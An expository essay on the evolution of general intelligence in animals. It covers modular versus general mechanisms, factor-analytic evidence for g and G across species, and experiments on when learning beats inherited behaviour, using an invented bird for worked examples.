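# Why general intelligence evolved in some animals, and which tasks make it pay

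## What general intelligence means in an animal, and why it needs explaining

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains, including problems the individual has not met before. A domain is a kind of problem, such as finding the way home, opening a nut or judging a rival. Humans clearly have this ability, and experiments suggest that mice, monkeys, apes and some birds have something like it. Animals also have behaviours that need little general intelligence, such as fleeing from a shape that moves overhead, and these work very well for much of what an animal has to do. Biologists and psychologists therefore ask why any lineage evolved a more general kind of mind, and what sort of life makes one worth having.

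Definitions for humans usually list reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning from experience. Animals cannot sit a written test, so Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, work with a more behavioural version. An intelligent animal gains new knowledge from its physical or social surroundings, uses it to act effectively in both familiar and new situations, and takes on problems it has never seen. (The statistical factors that researchers extract from test scores, g within a species and G between species, are attempts to measure this ability and should not be confused with it.)

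Mental mechanisms underlie the ability. A general mechanism serves many kinds of problem. Examples are working memory, which holds information in mind while the animal uses it, and learning by association. A specialised mechanism, or module, solves only one kind of problem. The mountain chickadee, a small songbird, hides food and depends on its caches through hard winters. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) describes field research in which chickadees that did better on tests of spatial memory were also more likely to survive the winter. Selection can improve this kind of memory without improving the bird's other abilities.

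Some researchers doubt that "general intelligence" is a real trait. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a reply to Burkart and colleagues, call it a statistical abstraction from which nothing can be concluded about how minds evolved. Two of those critics, Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, add that the usual list of intelligent traits comes from human psychology, and that the brain does not cleanly separate perceiving from thinking. Areas of the primate cortex that handle vision are also involved in working memory and in processing number. This criticism seems right as a warning against ranking species on a single scale with humans at the top. It is a weaker objection to the behavioural definition, which concerns only what an animal can learn to do and over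 how wide a range of problems. A crow and an ape could both do well by that standard using quite different mechanisms.

### The wasp that starts again

The digging wasp is the textbook example of a specialised mechanism. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Burkart and colleagues use her as their example of behaviour that looks reasoned but is not, because if the routine is interrupted at any point, she has to start it again from the beginning.

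The story is too simple. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result each time. Fabre also tried a second colony, where the wasps learned after a few trials to drag the cricket straight in, but the popular retellings left that colony out. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that gave up the routine after four to seven repeats. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times and ten abandoned the routine; the others stopped searching or did not finish. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey that a wasp pulls in carelessly can jam in the tunnel.

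Later work makes the wasp look even cleverer. Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied digging wasps on an English heath. According to the University of Exeter's publicity for their 2025 paper, a mother can remember up to nine nests at once and feeds her young in order of age. Only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. When the researchers swapped in a larger caterpillar at the start, the mother waited longer before bringing more food and started other offspring in the meantime. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered caterpillars to wasps that had come to check on a nest. Before the check, 22 of 25 refused the caterpillar, but 21 of 25 took it afterwards, often less than a minute later.

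So the wasp is a poor example of rigidity, but she may still be a fair example of specialisation. All this memory and scheduling serves one job, provisioning a brood, and none of these studies tested whether she could apply it to a different sort of problem. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* (2017) describes a less disputed case. Tadpoles on the adult's back trigger a fixed sequence in which the frog heads for water, inspects pools, drops off the tadpoles and goes home, yet the frog relies on long-term memory of the area to do it. A mechanism can involve plenty of learning and still be specialised, if the learning stays within one kind of problem.

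### Why generality is the puzzling case

If a problem recurs in much the same form over thousands of generations, natural selection can build in a solution, called a module. Burkart and colleagues point out that modules can run on modest amounts of nervous tissue and benefit the animal directly. A general mechanism seems to need a lot of additional brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it brings no benefit until the animal has learned something useful with it. The animal may fail to learn it, sometimes just through bad luck. On this reasoning, evolution should keep adding modules as new problems arise, and the vertebrates plausibly started with minds made of only a few modules. This doesn't explain why some lineages nevertheless evolved something more general.

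A general learner can go wrong in many ways. It has to pick out the few relevant things from everything it senses, then choose among possible actions, whose combinations multiply very fast. It often has to learn from only a few examples, because the events that matter most may be rare, and it may have to act before a predator arrives. Even a lesson learned well can be the wrong one. People readily learn where to find sugar and fat, for example, which served their ancestors better than it serves them. An animal that inherits its response to a hawk avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't have to learn what to notice or what to do.

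Burkart and colleagues think general mechanisms evolve together with inherited biases that guide what an animal notices and learns. For instance, animals readily learn to associate a taste with later nausea, but they don't readily associate a sound with it, because a specific bias guides a general learning process. Such biases make general mechanisms workable, but evolution has to produce them as well as the mechanisms, unless some already exist.

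The other half of the contrast, the claim that modules are easy to evolve, is less secure than it sounds. The usual argument is that selection can add or alter one module without disturbing the rest. But Burkart and colleagues themselves report that evidence of a specialised behaviour having its own separate piece of nervous system is rare, even in invertebrates, and that new functions seem mostly to reuse existing tissue. If so, a new module may disturb its neighbours. That makes the puzzle somewhat milder, but it remains because a big brain still has drawbacks and learning is still uncertain.

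### What natural selection rewards

An optimiser is a process that searches for designs that score well on some measure. Training a neural network is one example, and natural selection is another. In natural selection, the measure is fitness, the number of offspring an organism is expected to contribute to later generations. Individuals differ, some of their differences are inherited, and variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. A variant spreads or dwindles according to how it affects its carriers' fitness now, regardless of what it might lead to later.

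A trait can benefit its owner without becoming more common in the population. Sol and colleagues distinguish absolute fitness, the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation, from relative fitness, which compares that individual with the rest of its population. Natural selection depends on relative fitness. If a clever bird finds a new source of food and the whole flock follows it there, every bird does better than before, but the clever one gains no advantage over the others, so selection does not favor its cleverness.

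### Three questions that are easy to run together

Explaining why general intelligence evolved in some animals and not others involves at least three questions: whether it benefits the animal in its task environment, whether the species has the resources to support it, and whether small heritable steps can lead to it. A task environment is the set of problems an animal faces, together with how often each occurs and how much it matters.

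The dune hen, an invented ground-nesting bird, shows how the answers can differ. Her food changes from year to year: beetles under bark, then snails, then seeds in hard cases. A hen with fixed habits handles only one of these well. She leaves on average 2 young that live to breed, which keeps the population steady because every chick has two parents. A hen that could learn to open whatever the year brings would leave 3 if the extra brain tissue had no drawbacks, so this task environment favors generality.

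However, the larger brain takes longer to grow. Suppose the chicks need ten more days in the nest and snakes take 5% of those remaining each day. About 60% survive the extra ten days (0.95^10), which cuts the learner's 3 young to 1.8. The hen with fixed habits still leaves 2, so selection favors her even though generality is useful.

If the same birds live on an island with few snakes, where only 1% of chicks die each day, about 90% survive the extra ten days in the nest. The learner then raises 2.7 young to her neighbours' 2, but her larger brain may still never evolve. Suppose the general mechanism has two parts, a memory for how each food came open and the self-control to drop a method that has stopped working. Each part adds five days in the nest, and neither helps a bird feed without the other. A hen born with only one part therefore raises about 1.9 young, and her line shrinks by about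 5% a generation relative to her neighbours', even though having both parts would raise the figure to 2.7.

The example exaggerates the gap, since real memory comes in degrees and a little self-control may well be somewhat useful. The gap also closes if one of the parts is already useful for something else, as when a good memory helps the hen find her nest. But someone has to show that such steps exist. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, argue that any account of a complex ability has to explain how it could have grown gradually, through selection on heritable variation in simpler mechanisms. They suggest that evolution fine-tuned the processes by which animals combine separate elements into larger chunks. The easy-paths and hard-paths hypotheses differ on whether evolution finds a workable route from many starting points or only from a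 few.

There is little evidence from wild animals on whether differences in cognition are heritable. Sol and colleagues report that spatial memory is highly heritable in mountain chickadees, while studies of learning in Australian magpies and in toutouwai, a New Zealand robin, found no significant heritable variation. Those null results don't rule out heritable variation, because some birds in such tests are more frightened or less hungry than others, and this noise lowers estimates of heritability.

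Much of the literature focuses on whether general intelligence benefits an animal. Burkart and colleagues think this focus is no longer productive. They argue that almost any animal would gain from a slightly better memory for the food patches it has already emptied, so the benefits alone cannot explain why some species evolved bigger brains and others did not.

### Inherited modules and learned ones

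Before asking these questions about a real species, researchers need to know which of its skills come from general mechanisms, and watching adults is a bad way to find out. A skill that is fast, effortless and automatic looks like a module, but it may have become automatic in either of two ways.

Some skills develop automatically. A young cat responds to a small moving object with pieces of hunting behaviour, and although practice improves the movements, the cat doesn't have to learn the response. Other skills become automatic through learning. A chess player or algebra student starts slowly, using a lot of effort and working memory, and eventually sees the next move or step at once. Burkart and colleagues call the inherited skills primary modules and the learned ones secondary modules, and they think many animals have both. Chimpanzees from communities that use stick tools automatically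 perceive a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without such tools do not.

Speed and ease are therefore no guide to where a skill came from, but its distribution can be. An inherited module should appear in much the same form throughout a species, whereas learned modules vary with what each individual had the chance to learn. Members of one wild population tend to face the same problems and may all learn the same things, so comparing populations is more informative than comparing individuals within one. Researchers can also watch the young, who should go through a period of learning and practice if the skill is learned. The most powerful test is cross-fostering, in which one species or population raises the young of another. If the young grow up with their foster parents' habits, those habits cannot be inherited modules.

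The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Even face perception, one of psychology's standard examples of a module, depends on experience. Burkart and colleagues allow that some, or even all, of the specialised modules psychologists have proposed for humans could be learned, since so little is known about how they develop in childhood.

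## How general intelligence is measured, and which animals show it

Psychologists look for general intelligence in a species by giving many individuals the same set of tests, called a test battery, and checking whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others. People who score high on vocabulary, for example, tend to score high on arithmetic and on mentally rotating shapes. Burkart and colleagues report that a single common factor, called g, typically explains about 40% of the variation in human scores. The counterpart of g for the average scores of different species is called G.

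### From a table of correlations to g

Suppose a hundred of the invented dune hens take four tests: learning a maze, remembering which cup hides a beetle, switching to a new colour when the old one is no longer rewarded, and reaching around a glass barrier. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a hen's score on one can be used to predict her score on the other exactly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it.

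| | Maze | Memory | Switching | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Memory | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Switching | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Barrier | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern known as a positive manifold. Factor analysis checks whether one unmeasured quantity, g, could produce all of them. It treats each score as a multiple of the hen's g plus a remainder specific to that test. The correlation between a test and g is the test's loading. If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

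We can therefore work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Multiplying the maze–memory correlation by the maze–switching correlation, then dividing by the memory–switching correlation, gives the square of the maze loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for memory, 0.6 for switching and 0.5 for the barrier, and these four loadings reproduce all six correlations. Real tables never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g explains. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%.

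Many animal studies instead use principal component analysis, which divides up all the variance, including the noise. For the same table, the first component explains 57%. Even four unrelated tests would give a first component of at least 25%, because the four components add up to 100% and the first is the largest. In a small sample, chance raises it further. So "a general factor explained 30% of the variance" means little without the method and the number of tests. Careful researchers run a parallel analysis, which compares the result with what random or shuffled data would give.

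G is calculated in the same way as g, but from the average scores of species instead of the scores of individuals. Either factor can exist without the other. If three species average 30, 50 and 70 on memory, and the same on the barrier, the averages rise together and G is strong. But if birds with good memories are no better at the barrier than others of their species, there is no g in any of the three. If the species instead average 70, 50 and 30 on memory, and 30, 50 and 70 on the barrier, because one lives by hiding food and another by hunting around obstacles, there is no G. There could still be a g within each species if healthy birds beat sickly ones on both tests.

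Even a solid g does not show that the animals have a general mechanism. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, point out that some low-level property of brain tissue could raise or lower the performance of many separate modules at once. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, suggest a similar explanation for insects, that if a brain has few types of nerve cell, a mutation or virus that harms one type does damage almost everywhere. Abilities that start out independent may also improve each other as a young animal develops, so that they correlate by adulthood.

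Failing to find g in a species doesn't show that its members lack a general ability, either. If every hen had the same excellent working memory and used it for everything, it would create no differences between hens, and so no g. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g is a feature of a population sample and does not measure how general any individual is.

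### The evidence within species

The best evidence comes from mice. The standard battery has five tasks, including learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and navigating mazes. In 241 mice pooled from several experiments, the first factor explained 38% of the variance. In most of the smaller mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues list, it explained between 23% and 44%, although one study of 60 mice found no g.

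The mouse factor is more convincing because of how it relates to other traits. It did not simply reflect fear, stress or physical ability. Mice with a high g had better working memory and attention, searched a complex maze more efficiently, and were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out familiar ones. Training working memory raised g. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that the mouse tasks are basically all spatial, so correlations between them would be unsurprising. That seems too harsh, since the battery includes tasks involving odours and fear, but all the tasks test fairly simple kinds of learning.

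Few other species have passed checks like these. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until someone validates it.

Banerjee and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, though not every monkey took every task. All the tasks loaded positively on one factor, g, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54, and g explained about 13% of the variance on average. The monkeys' estimated g scores predicted which of two animals would do better on a task 64.5% of the time. Random scores did better than that in only about 2% of 10,000 simulations, so the factor is probably real, but it is weak. The low loadings may partly reflect unreliable tests.

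Results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann's team analysed 15 tasks taken by 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no g in either group. The chimpanzees had one factor for spatial tasks and another that mixed physical and social ones. William Hopkins and colleagues then tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks from the same battery and found a g with a heritability of about 53%. The results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reported that this g explained 19% of the variance. Thirteen unrelated tests would give about 8%, or more if some correlated by chance. If Herrmann's battery and method can miss g in human children, failing to find it in chimpanzees isn't strong evidence that chimpanzees lack it.

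One study found evidence of general intelligence in pigeons, but it is suggestive at best and depends on leaving out one task. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 birds on learning pairs of pictures, remembering a colour over a delay, coping with reversed rewards, and reaction time. With all four tasks included, the scores split into two components that explained 36% and 32% of the variance. Without reaction time, every score loaded positively on a first component that explained 44–45%. But this analysis had only four scores, so the first component had to explain at least 25%, and two of the scores came from the same memory task. Picture learning barely loaded on the component (0.16–0.25), and no correlation between tasks remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

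The honey bee result is the most surprising and the weakest. In *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023) trained 33 free-flying bees with colours and 22 others with odours. Each bee learned that one stimulus meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine, and then had to learn the reverse. Each also faced a harder puzzle, in which two stimuli brought sugar when presented separately but not when presented together. Bees that were good at the first discrimination tended to be good at the reversal (correlations of 0.53 and 0.60) and at the puzzle (0.42 and 0.46). Reversal and puzzle performance correlated at only 0.25 and 0.19, which samples of this size cannot distinguish from zero. Finke and colleagues stress specialisation, partly because their earlier work had found no clear link between how well a bee learns colours and how well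 it learns odours.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues ran a factor analysis on these data and found one factor in each group, explaining 46.8% of the variance for colours and 52.3% for odours, similar to the figures for humans. However, each bee had only three scores, two of them from successive phases of one task. The first discrimination loaded on the factor at 0.94 in one group and 0.997 in the other, so the "general" factor is almost the same as skill at that discrimination. The reanalysis also left out two further experiments with harnessed bees, in which the correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.33. The researchers rightly say that independent replication is crucial.

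### How strong the correlations are

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also object to the usual method of reducing many scores to one factor, because it can produce spurious results when misapplied and can hide the ecological and evolutionary causes of the variation. They instead fitted mixed models to a dataset that recorded how the animals were related. Such models can separate genetic from other sources of variation while keeping each ability distinct. This revealed genetic associations between abilities that they say would otherwise have stayed hidden.

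An average correlation of 0.185 between tests is nearly the same result as a g that explains 30–40% of the variance, although it sounds much weaker. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5, or 35%, of the variance. It would explain 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated. Factor analysis of the same correlations gives 18.5%. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from which of these numbers they report.

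The main reply to Poirier and colleagues is that animal tests are unreliable, and unreliable tests can't correlate strongly with anything. Woodley of Menie and colleagues use a standard formula in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.2.

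Animal tests may be even noisier than that. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis, found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean that the differences between individuals stayed exactly the same from one test to the next. With a repeatability of 0.28, the formula corrects an observed correlation of 0.185 to 0.66, but with 0.15 it gives 1.23, which is impossible for a correlation. So the true correlations could well be high, but we can't tell how high. The correction also assumes that the noise is random. If a hungry animal tries harder on every test that day, hunger also raises the observed correlation.

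Woodley of Menie and colleagues then collected figures for 12 species, mostly from the data of Poirier and colleagues, and found that the first factor explained between 17% of the variance (in 65 dogs) and 65% (in 46 Australian magpies). They also reanalysed an earlier study of 69 cleaner fish, reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, which had found three components of roughly equal size and no g. They gave each test equal weight, correlated each with the fish's average score, and found a factor that explained 29.9% of the variance. But three unrelated tests would give 33% by that method, because each test is itself a third of the average, so the reanalysis supports the original negative result. The team concedes that the factor explains less variance than a single test and calls for caution.

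Whether a study finds a general factor can depend on which tasks it uses. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, tested pheasant chicks on nine tasks and found no significant common factor. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 of the sets produced a significant factor, explaining 28–35% of the variance. A team that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported g in pheasants. Only 31 of the 200 chicks that hatched completed every trial, so the sample may also have favoured bold or hungry birds.

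It is unclear whether higher general intelligence (g) helps an animal breed. It correlated with mating success in 21 satin bowerbirds but not in 11 spotted bowerbirds. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, better performers had lower fledging success. The same paper warns that a single shared mechanism, such as associative learning, can make scores on several tests correlate without any broader ability.

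### Great apes tested for a year and a half

Much depends on whether individual animals have stable abilities, so it is useful to test the same animals repeatedly. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over 1.5 years. The tasks covered social cognition, reasoning about quantities, executive function (the control of attention and impulses) and inference. Apes that were good at a task were mostly still good at it a year later. Stable characteristics of the individual ape predicted performance better than temporary circumstances or group-level variables did.

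The team then added the same apes' scores from other tasks. Scores on nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with each other. Scores on social tasks, such as following a person's attention, did not correlate with the nonsocial scores or with each other. This looks like a partial g that covers nonsocial reasoning, with no separate factor for social intelligence.

Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* quotes Manuel Bohn as saying that the clusters of abilities one would expect from a human perspective did not appear. This may be because ape minds are organised differently from human minds. Another possible reason is the tests, since Bohn notes that nobody has built any specifically for the different parts of ape cognition. A psychologist may class both following a person's gaze and understanding a person's pointing as "social",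 but the two may draw on different skills in an ape, especially as the social partner is a human. The sample of 48 animals may also have been too small to show how abilities group.

The human side of the comparison is also not fully settled. Burkart and colleagues observe that human intelligence tests usually leave out social cognition, and that how it relates to general ability is poorly understood even in people.

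### Comparing species

Two large studies of primates found evidence for G. In one, Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) and found that genera that did well in one domain tended to do well in many others. Amici and colleagues say the general factor accounted for about 85% of the variance. Banerjee and colleagues say instead that it correctly predicted which of two genera would do better 85% of the time, compared with 64.5% for individual tamarins in their own study. Banerjee's description seems more likely to be right. It is a much more modest claim, since guessing would be right half the time, but it still suggests that primate genera differ more in general ability than tamarins do from one another.

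Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) used published reports of behaviour to compare 62 primate species on social learning, tool use, innovation, deception and extractive foraging (getting at food hidden in shells or wood). One factor explained over 65% of the variance. Counting published reports can mislead, because scientists watch chimpanzees more than they watch most monkeys, and may be quicker to write up a clever act by an animal they already think of as clever. One report of an ape using a new kind of stick to reach insects could also count as tool use, innovation and extractive foraging at once. However, this factor agreed with Deaner's, which came from experiments, and the two methods do not share all their weaknesses.

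Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, conclude that selection acted mainly on G as primate intelligence evolved. This doesn't follow from the correlations alone. Group life, for example, could favour several separate modules at once, and species with demanding social lives would then score high on all of them without having a more general ability.

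Comparing individuals directly gives a more mixed picture. Amici and colleagues analysed 17 tasks taken by 99 primates of seven species, all tested with comparable procedures. Some species did better across the board, and this species factor explained 17% of the variance. Differences specific to one domain, such as memory or inhibition, explained another 17%. We would expect a smaller G here, because four of the seven species were great apes, and a narrow range of species leaves less room for differences in overall ability. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues, in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, instead treat such ambiguous results as an anomaly to be solved. Amici and colleagues' results suggest that primate species differ in something general and also have their own strengths and weaknesses.

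### The distribution to be explained

Studies of g are a poor guide to which animals are clever, because g describes how scores vary together, not how high they are. Ranking species by their g figures would put honey bees above chimpanzees. To identify flexible species, researchers rely on experiments with unfamiliar problems and on observations from the wild. The widest direct comparison, MacLean and colleagues' test of 36 species, measured only self-control.

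The great apes usually come first in lists of animals with general intelligence. In tests by Herrmann's team, chimpanzees matched two-year-old children on problems about space, quantity and cause, although the children did better on social tasks. Some monkeys also stand out, such as the capuchins that crack nuts with stones. Among birds, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and cockatoos can open a series of unfamiliar locks. Elephants can coordinate with a partner to pull in food that neither could reach alone, and dolphins can follow new combinations of learned gestures. Octopuses open jars and learn mazes, despite living short and mostly solitary lives.

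These animals are scattered across the tree of life, and their closest relatives mostly show less general intelligence. The elephant's nearest living relatives are hyraxes and manatees, and the whale's is the hippopotamus. Octopuses are molluscs, like clams and snails. None of these relatives has shown comparable flexibility, though few researchers have tested hippopotamuses. The list probably favours animals that are easy to keep, willing to work for food or already known for being clever. But uneven testing can't explain a gap as large as the one between octopuses and clams.

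The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Crocodiles, lizards and turtles are more closely related to birds than mammals are, and they have not shown the abilities of crows, so the simplest explanation is that crows and apes evolved their flexibility separately. Their brains do similar work but are laid out differently. Much of a mammal's forebrain is a layered sheet, the neocortex, while most of the corresponding tissue in birds forms clusters. Flaim and Blaisdell describe a region in the pigeon called the nidopallium caudolaterale as the bird equivalent of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the mammalian neocortex. Cells there keep firing while a pigeon holds a picture in mind, and this firing depends on the chemical messenger dopamine, much as in monkeys.

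Similar function could still be inherited from a common ancestor, so studies of how the brains develop are better evidence of whether it evolved separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice. It found that the neurons of corresponding sensory circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited many of the same types of neuron and evolved complex circuits from them independently. Octopuses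 are more distantly related to both, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

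## Changing environments: when learning beats inherited behaviour

Apes, crows and octopuses seem to have evolved their flexibility separately, so biologists look for conditions that could have favoured it more than once. A changing environment is an obvious candidate, because inherited behaviour changes only over generations, whereas an animal that learns can adjust within its own life. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, calls this ability to adjust the most widely accepted benefit of learning. Learning is one part of general intelligence, but the other parts depend on it, and researchers can watch it evolve in a laboratory.

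Change favours learning only if what the animal learns today is still true tomorrow. *On the Evolution of Learning* points out that if the past and present carry no information about the future, there is nothing to learn, and any drawback of learning will count against it. But if the best action is the same in every generation, selection can make it innate. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that learning has the advantage when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. A young animal's own early experience is then a better guide than its parents' habits.

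### Two foods and twenty choices

Suppose the dune hen, the invented bird from the earlier examples, has only two foods, beetles and snails. In any one lifetime, one of them is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and she makes 20 choices between them. A hen that learns begins by sampling at random. If she needs four choices to find out which food is good, she earns 2 on average from those four and 16 from the rest, a total of 18. In general, a learner who has T choices and samples for k of them earns T − k/2. (With foods this different, a perfect learner would need only one try, but real animals are slower and real food is more variable.)

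A hen with an inherited preference doesn't sample. If her preference is right with probability p, she earns 20p on average, which is more than the learning hen's 18 only if p is above 0.9. A hen whose inherited preference was right 80% of the time would therefore earn less than one that learns.

The break-even point, 1 − k/(2T), is higher when the hen makes more choices in her life, because she has longer to use what she learns. It is 0.6 with five choices and 0.98 with a hundred. Learning may also have other drawbacks, such as extra brain tissue that uses up food. If that tissue uses 2 units, the learner is left with 16, and the inherited preference does better whenever p is above 0.8.

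Now suppose the good food changes during the hen's life, and she notices each change at once and starts sampling again. One change halfway through leaves her with 16, and a change every five choices leaves her with 12. With a change every four choices she never stops sampling and gets 10, which is also the average for a hen that eats only beetles. If a coin toss decides which food is good before every choice, the environment changes far more than the one we started with, but she can't use sampling to predict the next choice. Both hens again average 10, and the learner does worse if learning has any drawback.

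Change that follows a strict pattern can also favour inherited behaviour. If beetles and snails alternate as the good food, a hen that always picks whichever was good last time gets almost nothing, while a hen born with a rule to pick the other one is nearly always right. *Origins of Knowledge* lists a similar preference, for moving on after a success, among the built-in biases of foraging birds. This makes sense for a nectar feeder, because a flower it has just drained takes time to refill.

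The average of 20p also understates the value of learning when bad years hit the whole population at once. Suppose p is 0.95, so the inherited preference earns 19 on average and seems to beat the learner's 18. If each hen lives in her own patch of ground, 95% of the hens with the preference do well in every generation, and the average is a fair guide. But if the whole population faces the same conditions, about once in twenty generations every hen with the preference starves and the line dies out. Biologists therefore compare lines across changing generations by the geometric mean, which multiplies the results of successive generations instead of adding them, so a single zero brings the mean to zero.

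### Flies that evolved to learn

Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory with fruit flies. They used experimental evolution, in which researchers set up an environment and see what evolves in it, rather than breeding from the best learners. *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) notes that biologists know a lot about how learning works but have few hard facts about how it evolves.

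*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä 2009), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment on flies that varied fixity and reliability over 30 generations. Fixity is how consistently the same action was the best one, which corresponds to p in the hen example. Reliability is how well a fly's experience predicted the best action. The hen's experience was perfectly reliable once she had finished sampling. If experience indicates the right food only with probability r, and learning itself does not reduce fitness, then following experience beats an inherited preference when r is greater than p. Low fixity should therefore not be enough for learning to evolve if experience is also unreliable. As predicted, the combination of fixity and reliability determined whether learning or non-learning evolved in the flies.

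Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had already shown how quickly flies can evolve to learn better. Mery describes an experiment in which, every generation, 150 flies from each of eight experimental populations chose whether to lay their eggs on jelly made with orange juice or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, which tastes bitter. For the next six hours, neither did. Mery bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones, so an inherited taste for either would have helped only half the time. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

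At first the bitter fruit had no effect on where the flies laid their eggs later. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours before. They changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to the bitter fruit, while the controls needed three to five. They also remembered for at least three hours, whereas the controls' memory had faded after two. With enough training, however, the controls reached the same level. Selection had improved an existing ability, which is much easier than creating a new one. Mery estimates that by generation 23 better learning would have given the experimental flies a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness over the controls under these conditions.

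### What learning costs a fly

Learning is useful and evolves fast, so it is odd that wild flies aren't already better at it. One disadvantage of learning is that beginners make mistakes. The learner in the hen example wastes half of her first four choices, and bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower properly. Mery and Kawecki looked for other disadvantages.

They first asked whether the ability to learn puts a fly at a disadvantage even if it never uses it. At generation 37, Mery put ten eggs from each line into a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and let the larvae compete for food. With 125 mg of yeast, larvae from the learning lines and the control lines survived equally well. With 50 mg or 25 mg, larvae from the learning lines did worse. None of these larvae had been trained, so the difference came from their genes. Crossing the lines gave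 the same result, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation.

Using the ability to learn also seems to reduce egg-laying. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) kept flies on limited food for 24 days and trained them to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. From about day 12, flies from the high-learning lines laid progressively fewer eggs than flies from the same lines that had nothing to learn. Flies from unselected lines, which showed no detectable learning in this set-up, had no such drop, so the quinine used in training probably did not cause it. Late in the experiment, egg-laying fell most in the high-learning lines that still learned well. Mery's thesis gives a correlation of −0.93 for the last six days, but from only five lines.

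The drop could come from the energy that learning uses, or from confusion, if old lessons pile up until a fly avoids both fruits. Mery thinks confusion is less likely, because it should have made the same lines worse at both learning and laying eggs. Either way, the experiment adds to Stephens's argument. An animal that has to learn a new lesson every day may lose more than it gains from learning, even if each lesson stays true long enough to be useful.

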